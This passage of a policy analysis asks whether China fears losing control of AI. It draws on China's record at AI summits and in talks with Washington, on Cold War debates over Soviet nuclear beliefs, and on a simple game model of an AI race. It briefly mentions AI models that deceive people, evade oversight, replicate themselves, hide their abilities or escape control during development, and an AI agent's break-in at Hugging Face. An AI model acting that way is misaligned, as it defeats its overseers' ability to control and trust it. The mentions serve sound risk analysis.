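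If the PLA kept an effective weapon out of service because its crews couldn't reliably stop it, that would be stronger evidence that China takes AI risk seriously, though outsiders might never hear of it. Delaying a flagship AI model would also be stronger evidence. The PLA may not yet be able to identify such weapons. Several of the writers Bresnick studied complained that China lacks good standards for testing military AI.

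### The American comparison

The Pentagon wants much the same things from AI as the PLA does. Its Maven Smart System helps commanders make sense of battlefield data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the PLA's priorities don't differ markedly from those of other countries. Bresnick says that Chinese experts' concerns about untrustworthy AI also largely match the Pentagon's.

The main difference is that Washington has published more of its rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, has no known public equivalent in China. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some weapons before the military develops or fields them. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, but because it is public, outsiders can notice if the Pentagon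 weakens it.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo that moving too slowly on AI was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. A Chinese analyst could quote this as proof that Washington doesn't fear losing control of AI. The memo would be better evidence than most of what Western analysts have from the PLA, because Hegseth outranks every officer in the RAND sample. Yet ten months later Bessent listed an agreement to keep humans involved in military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

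## What China's record at AI summits and in talks with Washington shows

China has taken part in all four large international AI summits since 2023 and signed the main declaration at three. It has also discussed AI with the Biden and second Trump administrations. Neither administration formally proposed a slowdown, so these meetings don't show whether Beijing would accept one, though they provide some evidence of why it attends.

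### What China signed at the four summits

The summits produced five main texts, because leaders and ministers issued separate ones in Seoul.

| Summit and text | China | United States | Britain | What the text says about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023: declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems of control |
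| Seoul, May 2024: leaders' declaration | Not in the session | Signed | Signed | Builds on Bletchley and backs cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministers' statement | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed | Describes models that evade oversight or copy themselves |
| Paris, February 2025: statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Declined | Declined | Very little |
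| New Delhi, February 2026: declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | Very little |

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China to Bletchley over the objections of his predecessor Liz Truss, who thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. But British officials had said in advance that China might not join sessions for like-minded countries. On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release, the summit's most practical measure. China was not in that group, though it had signed the summit's warning.

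Singer and colleagues think the presence of prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley and similar forums helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though still a lower priority than growth. This is compatible with Sheehan's doubts about the signature itself, since China may have attended to avoid exclusion and its attendance may still have strengthened the position of scientists worried about AI risk.

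The Seoul summit is the most awkward one for people who see China as a partner. Ministers there wrote that severe risks could come from models that deceive people, evade safeguards or replicate without human permission, and they agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. Their statement comes much closer to describing loss of control than the Paris or Delhi texts do. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed it, but China did not, although it had a representative at the meeting. A sceptic can conclude that Beijing won't sign statements that describe the risks in specific terms.

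The content was probably not the whole problem, though, since TC260 described similar dangers in its first safety framework four months later. Chinese officials may not have wanted to agree thresholds with foreigners. They may also have resented endorsing the work of a group whose leaders had met without China the day before. People who take the friendlier view can add that Zhipu signed the companies' safety commitments in Seoul, which it probably would not have done against Beijing's wishes.

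The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed the summit text and the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security, so neither its refusal nor China's signature shows how seriously that government takes AI risk. Vice President JD Vance warned other countries in his speech there against depending on technology from authoritarian regimes. Singer and colleagues were more encouraged by China's launch of CnAISDA on the margins of the summit.

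All three countries signed the New Delhi declaration, the first summit declaration since Bletchley to carry both American and Chinese signatures. Supporters of cooperation could welcome that, but its commitments were voluntary, and Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated there that Washington rejected global governance of AI. Since Washington could sign while holding that position, signing cannot have required much of Beijing.

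### CnAISDA

Singer and his colleagues based their study of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents. They describe it as a coalition of existing institutions: universities, above all Tsinghua; state-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The association lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Its prominent figures include Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

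The researchers were surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development among the members, since it has played only a small part in international discussions of AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor industry association, and offers services to the arms industry. It may be there to handle administration, or to speak for development among so many people who worry about safety.

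CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. It is a network of existing institutions, whereas the American and British institutes began as new government bodies. This does not necessarily make it weaker, since Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing institutions. The network design also lets Beijing avoid choosing one institution to lead on safety. CnAISDA concentrates on catastrophic risks, and in that respect it is closer to the original institutes than many newer ones are.

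The association's leaders say it has the government's support. Singer and his colleagues find this credible but can't tell what the exact relationship is. The association's funding would be a poor guide to it because the members have their own staff and budgets. They could do a lot of testing in Shanghai or Beijing even if the association's budget were tiny, and a large budget might pay mostly for conferences.

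The researchers suspect that Beijing backed the association mainly out of "aspirations for global participation." They base this largely on its launch at a foreign summit and its lack of domestic work. But they also think many of the experts involved sincerely fear AI catastrophe. A government that wanted a role in international discussions had good reason to send such people, because foreign scientists already knew and trusted them.

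That arrangement could still change policy in China. Singer and his colleagues thought a speech by Xi suggested that the group might already be influencing the leadership. They also noted that Beijing, which usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, had accepted a discussion of frontier AI outside it.

### Who kept China out of the institutes' network

China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. The network grew out of a statement of intent that leaders adopted in Seoul, at a session China did not join. It held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members.

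The founders could have included China even though CnAISDA did not exist until three months later. Australia and Kenya became founding members before either had opened an institute, and Kenya had not been part of the Seoul leaders' session either. Most of the responsibility for China's original absence therefore lies with the founders, above all Washington, which organised the meeting.

It is harder to say who is responsible for China's absence since February 2025. No Chinese application to join is publicly known, nor is any refusal. Singer and his colleagues expected contact with the Americans to be difficult because of hawkish attitudes in both countries, the Trump administration's emphasis on AI's opportunities, and doubts about the future of the American institute, which Washington had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outsiders can't treat China's absence from a group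 that never invited it as evidence that it doesn't care about safety.

### From Geneva to Washington

The first formal talks between the two governments on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Beijing's own account partly confirms McGuire's complaint that China sent diplomats to protest about chips. A foreign ministry official led the delegation, which objected to American restrictions. But the Chinese announcement also listed participants from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the CAC, though they may have said little and weren't necessarily engineers.

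The White House said the American side had complained too, about China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement. Both later spoke of a second round, but none took place before President Biden left office.

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks on AI. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing on guardrails. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels uncertain. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) offers an explanation that has little to do with AI, namely that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

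What came next fits that explanation fairly well. The two governments held their first AI session of Trump's second term on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, during the eighth round of trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry spokesman, describing the round, went through tariffs, a trade council, an investment council and an extension of earlier arrangements, and gave the AI dialogue one sentence with no details.

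The American side said more about the agenda. Bessent told CNBC he hoped the two sides could begin work on protocols for the main dangers, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) ("Bessent says China and the US will discuss AI safety again in Shenzhen in two months"). This is evidence that loss of control had reached the agenda of official talks, but it comes from the American side and describes what Bessent hoped to discuss.

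### One agreement in two texts

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

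| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

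The texts are almost identical in substance, and neither contains much. Exchanging views commits neither government to change anything. Neither text mentions loss of control, testing or the armed forces.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese passages don't use the term. The discrepancy is small, but this is one of the few American claims about what Beijing accepted that can be checked against a Chinese text, and the text doesn't support it. That is a reason for caution about the broader promises that Bessent later said Xi had made on military AI.

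The name could also cause practical trouble. If American regulators defined super intelligence (SI) as only the most capable systems, Chinese officials might treat a serious accident with an ordinary agent as an AI incident while their American counterparts did not count it as an SI incident.

Neither government has said what should trigger an alert. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese company in the same way as in the Hugging Face break-in, neither text specifies whether Washington would have to report it, how soon, or whether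 it would have to share technical details that might help the Chinese company stop the attack.

### Whether the November exchange took place

The two governments' published statements do not establish that it did. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate during incidents. On 10 November he said in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

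Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting lasted an hour, and that Trump raised Iran, oil shipments, the trade balance and American farmers in his opening remarks alone. They are therefore unlikely to have compared testing methods in any depth. The consultant George Chen told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips.

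In public, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Neither government has published a text of the guardrails that Trump said they had agreed on.

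AsiaOne's report of Bessent's CNBC interview the next day mentions neither a session of the SI Dialogue nor an exchange on testing. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin still listed the next dialogue as due that month. The caption accompanied the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"). Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

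Officials may have met at the summit without announcing it, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. By 5 December, neither government had published a date, a list of participants or an agenda for a separate session. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether China sent anyone who understands how advanced models work, which would have been among the most useful facts about the meeting.

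### Fear, status and information

China's attendance at these meetings doesn't show whether it feared losing control of AI, because Washington asked for so little. In September and again in November, Trump was the leader who spoke against guardrails. Xi risked little by calling for more cooperation, since he could expect Trump to turn down anything demanding. Neither Xi's calls nor the lack of a slowdown is strong evidence of how seriously China takes the risk.

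A desire for status explains more of the record than the other motives. At Bletchley, the Chinese vice minister stressed that all countries had an equal right to develop AI. China did not join the Seoul texts after missing the leaders' session, and it backed a safety institute designed mainly to represent the country abroad. Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans had asked for AI talks because they feared losing their lead, according to Asia Times (2026). The commerce ministry barely mentioned the September dialogue, but the *Global Times* put it in a headline, as did China Daily in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

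Chinese officials also describe the AI dialogue as part of a relationship between equals. After the May summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) referred to building strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue integral to that vision and listed "respect" first, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

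China's choice of venues also suggests that it cares more about having a full seat in a body than about whether the body belongs to the UN. Guo said that the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance. When the United States and nine other countries signed their own AI declaration in November, his colleague Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", as Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reported. Yet Beijing has founded WAICO outside the UN and sends CnAISDA to non-UN meetings.

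The pursuit of status may not fully explain China's conduct, however. Announcing the incident channel brought some prestige, since commentators compared it to the Cold War hotline, but building and staffing it would bring very little. Evidence that Beijing had done so would therefore help to show that it was concerned about the risks and not only seeking status.

Both governments can legitimately use the talks to gather information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials could reason the same way, and the exchange on testing methods that Bessent expected would be especially useful to the country that is behind.

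But the public record gives this motive little support. A government seeking technical information would send specialists and press for long working sessions. In Geneva, by McGuire's account, only the Americans did so. In September China held the AI session inside a trade negotiation. Beijing may also learn more from spies and published papers than it would from an American official. Still, the motive can't be ruled out, because if Beijing wanted information, it would probably keep quiet about what it learned.

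Curious and frightened governments might both send specialists, so attendance lists would be more useful for telling fear from a desire for status than for telling it from curiosity. Better evidence of fear would be Chinese specialists offering information as well as asking for it. Anyone who came to learn would ask how American laboratories detect a model that hides its abilities, but frightened specialists would also have a reason to describe a Chinese model that had hidden its own, because a warning helps only if the other side knows what to look for.

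On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi met Trump anyway and called for cooperation on AI. This counts somewhat against the view that Beijing talks about safety mainly to get chips. It is weak evidence that Beijing fears AI, though, because Xi was hosting the summit and also wanted to preserve the trade truce, a motive CSIS emphasises.

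A serious quarrel with Washington would be a better test. Beijing suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. Chinese leaders presumably still took climate change and nuclear war seriously, so suspending the AI dialogue in a similar dispute would not prove that they were unafraid of AI. Continuing it would be much more informative. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed and Chinese specialists still came to the next AI session, a wish for good trade relations could not explain their attendance, and a wish for status would explain it only poorly.

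## The Cold War dispute over whether Soviet leaders thought nuclear war winnable

In the late 1970s, Western analysts argued over whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. As in the debate over China and AI, they were trying to work out from outside whether a secretive Communist leadership feared a catastrophic technology. The earlier argument is easier to judge because researchers later asked Soviet officers what they and their leaders had believed.

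### Team B and Richard Pipes

American policy relied heavily on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would attack if the other could always destroy it in return. In their joint estimates, US intelligence agencies tended to assume that Soviet leaders thought much the same way. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let outside experts led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes challenge the estimates. The group became known as Team B. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team wrote that the Soviet leadership "seems to have concluded that nuclear war could be fought and won."

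Team B thought Soviet leaders would avoid nuclear war if they could and use their growing forces to intimidate other countries, but would expect to come out ahead if war came. It accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. It said they knew from satellites what the Soviets were building but relied on American experience to explain why.

Team B drew part of its evidence from Soviet military writing, which treated war as a continuation of policy even in the nuclear age. *Military Strategy* (1962), a standard Soviet work, rejects a British writer's claim that all-out nuclear war would mean "utter mutual annihilation". Team B argued that Communist rulers had to mean what they told their own people, since saying something very different from what they meant would disorganise their administration. It assumed that anything milder they told Westerners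 in private was meant to influence foreign opinion.

Team B also pointed to Soviet civil defence. According to a 1969 Soviet manual, preparation could limit losses to between 5% and 8% of the urban population. Team B estimated that Moscow was spending the equivalent of about $1 billion a year on civil defence, and US intelligence had identified more than 700 military facilities strengthened against nuclear attack. The team reasoned that Soviet leaders would not prepare so hard to survive a nuclear war if they expected it to destroy their society.

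Its best argument was that official analysts had already been wrong about Soviet restraint in building missiles, so there was less reason to believe them about it again. In 1964 they had seen no reason to think that Moscow wanted to match the American number of intercontinental missiles, but by 1968 they expected it to overtake the United States soon.

Pipes made the case publicly in July 1977 in a *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He argued that Soviet doctrine called for striking first if war looked imminent, achieving numerical superiority, destroying the enemy's weapons and protecting the population. He added that a country that had lost perhaps 60 million people to wars, famine and purges since 1914 must have its own idea of unacceptable damage. The Harvard Crimson's *US Defense* (1977) reported that he predicted that October that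 the Soviets would be ahead in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

The claim that Soviet leaders thought nuclear war winnable quickly entered politics. In her 1977 newsletter *Is Nuclear War Winnable*, the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly wrote that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war, while American leaders sought only a paper agreement.

Team B's own account of its methods gives reasons to treat its conclusions with caution. Bush's experiment deliberately recruited people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and gave them at most twelve weeks. Some of their reasoning was hard to disprove. They attributed Moscow's caution in past crises to weakness, so they expected it to fade as Soviet forces grew. When they found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, they suggested that Moscow might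 already have deployed one. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted some of the team's technical criticisms but objected that it represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion".

### Garthoff's reply

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who had served on the American delegation to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), answered Pipes in the journal *International Security* in 1978. Much of his evidence came from *Military Thought*, a Soviet General Staff journal restricted to officers, so its contributors had little reason to write for Western readers. He showed that by the late 1960s they acknowledged that each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

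Garthoff distinguished two questions that Soviet writers treated separately: whether nuclear war could serve any political purpose, and how the armed forces should fight if it came anyway. An officer writing about how to fight could hardly tell his troops they were bound to lose. Garthoff therefore thought Pipes had mistaken professional advice on fighting a nuclear war for a political judgment that the war was worth fighting.

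He also cited the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which Moscow accepted strict limits on missile defences and so left most of its cities open to retaliation. A government that expected to survive a nuclear war would presumably have wanted those defences. Team B thought instead that Soviet leaders signed because they expected to lose a race in missile defence to superior American technology, but to win one in civil defence because they controlled a disciplined population. The treaty itself was consistent with either explanation.

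Brezhnev's own statements did not settle the dispute either. In January 1977 he called it absurd to say that the Soviet Union sought superiority in order to strike first. According to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, he later described nuclear war as "unwinnable" and "madness", and in 1982 he promised the United Nations not to use nuclear weapons first. Sceptics could dismiss these statements as insincere. The Hoover Institution has claimed that from the late 1960s Moscow went to great lengths to persuade Americans that it shared their ideas about nuclear weapons.

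Fritz Ermarth, who had briefed Team B, took a middle position in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*. In his account, the Soviets wanted to be able to survive a nuclear war and defeat their main enemy if deterrence failed, and they thought that pursuing this ability would help prevent such a war. If he was right, Team B could not determine what Soviet leaders expected to happen in a war from most of the shelters and missiles it counted.

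### What the Soviet officers said later

As the Soviet Union was collapsing, researchers working for the Pentagon began interviewing its senior officers, military analysts and weapons officials. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) compared the interviewees' answers with what Americans had believed during those years.

The best-known story comes from a 1972 command exercise, at which Soviet leaders were told that a hypothetical American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industrial capacity. When Brezhnev had to press a button, he "trembled" and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, take the story from the recollections of a general who was there.

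One man's memory of a frightened leader is weak evidence, but other evidence supports it. A Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. According to official ideology, the country could survive a nuclear war, but the interviews suggest that no one in the leadership believed this.

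The interviews support some of Team B's other claims better than its main one:

| Claim by Team B | What the interviews suggest |
|---|---|
| Soviet leaders thought nuclear war winnable | They did not, at least from the late 1960s |
| Moscow sought superiority | Largely right, though officers said they feared an American lead |
| Moscow would strike first if an attack looked imminent | This remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980 |
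| The build-up followed the leadership's long-term plan | Weapons makers pushed through more missiles than the armed forces wanted |

Garthoff later wrote in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. That goes too far, since the team took the possibility of a pre-emptive strike more seriously than many officials did. But Podvig (2008), drawing on Soviet archives, showed in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that American analysts had overestimated how accurate Soviet missiles were and how well their silos would withstand an attack. As a result, the build-up had looked more like preparation for victory than it was.

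Team B had inferred the leaders' intentions from what the factories produced, so it matters how much the weapons makers themselves influenced production. Former officials said that rival design bureaus built different missiles for the same job, and that industry resisted cuts because they would cause unemployment. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not convinced that industry had this much influence over the size of the force.

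Interviews conducted years later have other weaknesses. Memories fade, and officers of a defeated superpower had reason to say they had always dreaded war. The 1968 study is therefore better evidence than a general's claim in the 1990s that everyone knew victory was impossible, though the study's findings also reach Western readers through the interviews.

Soviet leaders hid some of their fear of nuclear war from their own side. According to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, they never published the findings behind the 1972 briefing because they thought doing so would damage morale too much. Later Soviet models were designed to understate the destruction so that nuclear war would look less suicidal. Team B was therefore wrong to assume that Communist rulers had to tell their own people what they really thought.

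The *Qiushi* article on AI and human survival raises a similar problem, because its value as evidence depends partly on its audience of Party officials. But the Soviet leaders misled their subordinates by playing down the danger, and a Chinese leadership with the same worry about morale would not print a warning of extinction. The Soviet case therefore gives more reason to distrust reassuring Chinese texts than alarming ones.

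Soviet officers had also misread the Americans. Satellite photographs showed them that American missile silos were relatively poorly protected and close together. They concluded that Washington must mean to fire the missiles first, since many would not survive an attack. Almost all those interviewed had thought that the United States was preparing a first strike. American war plans did include an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack, so each side had grounds for seeing the other's preparations as a sign that it wanted to fight.

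Some people still defend Team B. In March 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* reprinted parts of Team B's report and said that mirror-imaging, the assumption that others think as we do, still distorts American assessments of adversaries. The warning is sound, and it applies to Westerners who assume that Chinese leaders must share their fears about AI. Team B's mistake was to conclude that Soviet leaders thought differently when it had shown only that they might.

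### The Able Archer exercise

In November 1983 NATO commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations were already very bad, and Soviet intelligence officers had orders to watch for signs of a surprise attack. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert.

US intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and attributed much of Moscow's alarm to propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had pressed for the Team B experiment, re-examined the episode in 1990. In its review, declassified in 2015, the board concluded that the Soviet fear had probably been real and that the United States might have put the relationship "on a hair trigger". Propaganda is a poor explanation for the air alert, since Moscow didn't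 publicize it.

Historians still disagree about how dangerous the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer was. Simon Miles argued in 2020 that it did not bring the two sides close to war. Even if he is right, the Americans who dismissed Soviet alarm took a risk, because they could not be sure it was insincere.

Able Archer also suggests that fear may not make a government easier to deal with. Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, but they also feared that Washington would start one, which could have led them to strike first. Similarly, Chinese leaders might seek American help if they feared losing control of AI, but might take greater risks to catch up if they feared what Americans would do with a lead.

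### Agreements during the dispute

The two governments signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979 without first establishing each other's beliefs, while Pipes and Garthoff still disagreed. *The SALT Process* (1979), an essay by a member of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes a trip to Geneva in 1978 to question the negotiators before the treaty reached the Senate. The Senate never ratified the treaty, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but both sides largely kept to its limits for several years.

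In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The following April the CIA (1986) judged that Soviet leaders were preparing their forces in case they had to fight one. Both statements could be true. In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors to check that they did.

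Moscow's compliance with arms treaties depended heavily on what Washington could see. SALT limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and Moscow secretly broke it. The same leadership signed the missile limits and the biological ban, so its general attitude to agreements can't explain the difference.

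The treaties show that rivals can limit weapons without trusting each other's beliefs, but they left each country able to destroy the other.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

Pipes and Garthoff disagreed about how Soviet leaders viewed nuclear war, but nobody in that dispute doubted that nuclear weapons worked. The American and Soviet governments knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and each had carried out hundreds of test explosions, so Soviet planners could give Brezhnev an estimate of the dead. Chinese leaders may not agree that loss of control over AI is a danger at all. Experts disagree about whether it will happen, so no Chinese official could give Xi a comparable figure. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that an AI agent could attack outside systems, but not that people could permanently lose the ability to stop one.

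Soviet leaders could dread nuclear war and still build missiles, because the catastrophe would come mainly from firing them. An AI system, however, might escape control during development, before anyone had decided to use it. Fear of that outcome is therefore a stronger reason to slow AI development than fear of nuclear war was to stop building missiles. This makes China's rapid AI development somewhat better evidence of a lack of fear than the Soviet build-up was, though still far from proof.

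Most leading AI developers are private companies. If state-owned Soviet factories could build missiles that the armed forces didn't want, a new model from Moonshot or DeepSeek is even weaker evidence of what Xi wants. Private ownership would also make an agreement harder to carry out. Brezhnev and his American counterparts controlled the missiles they agreed to limit, but Washington and Beijing would have to enforce limits on companies with customers, investors and foreign competitors to consider.

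Verification would be harder too. A missile silo takes a long time to build and stays where it is. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or running an online shop. If someone copies a finished model to another country, satellites may have nothing to detect. Inspectors could perhaps monitor large concentrations of advanced chips, but they would learn much less about an AI's abilities from counting chips than they learned about a missile force from counting launchers.

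The closest nuclear parallel to losing control of AI may be a Soviet plan called "Dead Hand". Its designers considered having sensors launch missiles automatically if they detected the light, shock or radiation of an incoming attack. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich told the Pentagon's researchers that the Soviets had judged such a system too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing it. Several others said that the Soviets had deployed the automatic trigger but would have activated it only in a crisis. Although the Cold War was over and the officers were willing to talk, Burr and Savranskaya could not say for certain whether the Soviet Union had been prepared to let a machine start its retaliation.

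## How beliefs about China enter arguments for racing

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without agreeing on what each other's leaders believed. In the race argument, by contrast, a belief about the rival carries much of the weight. The argument, which AI companies often make in Washington, has four premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will be able to dominate the others.
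2. If the United States slowed down, China would not.
3. No agreement would change this, because China would refuse to sign or would secretly cheat.
4. For Americans, a Chinese victory would be worse than the dangers of a race.

The conclusion is that the United States must not slow down.

How seriously China takes AI risk bears on the second and third premises. The fourth concerns how bad Americans think a Chinese victory would be, and it can justify taking a serious risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead, but they would hold back if they put the chance of China building one at 5%.

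Katzke and Futerman also point out that a government has no reason to race for superintelligence unless it knows what the technology could do. The argument for racing therefore holds only if Chinese leaders believe superintelligence would be powerful but won't hold back, because they fear it too little or distrust Washington too much. Leaders who see AI as an ordinary industrial technology don't fit that description, even if they never think about losing control of it.

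In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an argument for racing that depends less on Chinese sincerity. He wanted the United States to build a lead, use part of it to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. His argument still relies on a forecast that China will submit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he assumed China would not attack first, that Beijing would give in without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would care enough about safety.

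### A two-player example

The table uses invented numbers to show when a belief about China should change American policy. It assumes that the United States and China each either restrain their AI development or race, and must choose without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the United States in three cases.

| Outcome | Basic case | Racing alone pays more | Verification |
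|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the United States races | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Restraint is better if the chance that China restrains is** | **above 2/3** | **never high enough** | **above 1/3** |

Let p be the probability that China shows restraint. In the basic case, if the United States shows restraint, it gets 4 if China does too and 0 if China races, so its expected payoff is 4p. If the United States races, it gets 3 if China shows restraint and 2 if China races, so its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better for the United States when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which requires p to be greater than 2/3.

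The United States loses two points if it holds back while China races, but only one if it races when China would have held back. It should therefore hold back only if China is more than twice as likely to hold back as to race.

In the second case, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Perfect proof of Chinese sincerity would make no difference, because the United States would do best by taking advantage of that sincerity.

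In the third case, inspections reveal Chinese cheating early enough for the United States to resume its own work before falling far behind, though they can't prevent the cheating. This raises the worst payoff to 1.5 and lowers the threshold to 1/3. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that China will hold back should therefore race in the basic case but hold back in this one, even though their beliefs about Chinese leaders are the same in both. If the payoff from racing alone were 5, the same inspections wouldn't help, because racing would still be better at any p.

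People who fear the race itself enough can reach the opposite extreme. They might think it worse for both countries to race than for China to race alone, because competition makes both more reckless. If they also consider mutual restraint the best outcome, they should want the United States to hold back regardless of what China does.

The value of p depends on whether Chinese leaders trust Washington to hold back, as well as on whether they fear losing control of AI. If China's payoffs match the basic case, it will race unless it thinks American restraint is more than two-thirds likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Chinese leaders are frightened enough to want mutual restraint, and a 75% chance that such leaders would trust Washington to hold back. If less frightened leaders would always race, p is 60%, which is too low for restraint in the basic case but easily high enough with verification.

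### The stag hunt and the security dilemma

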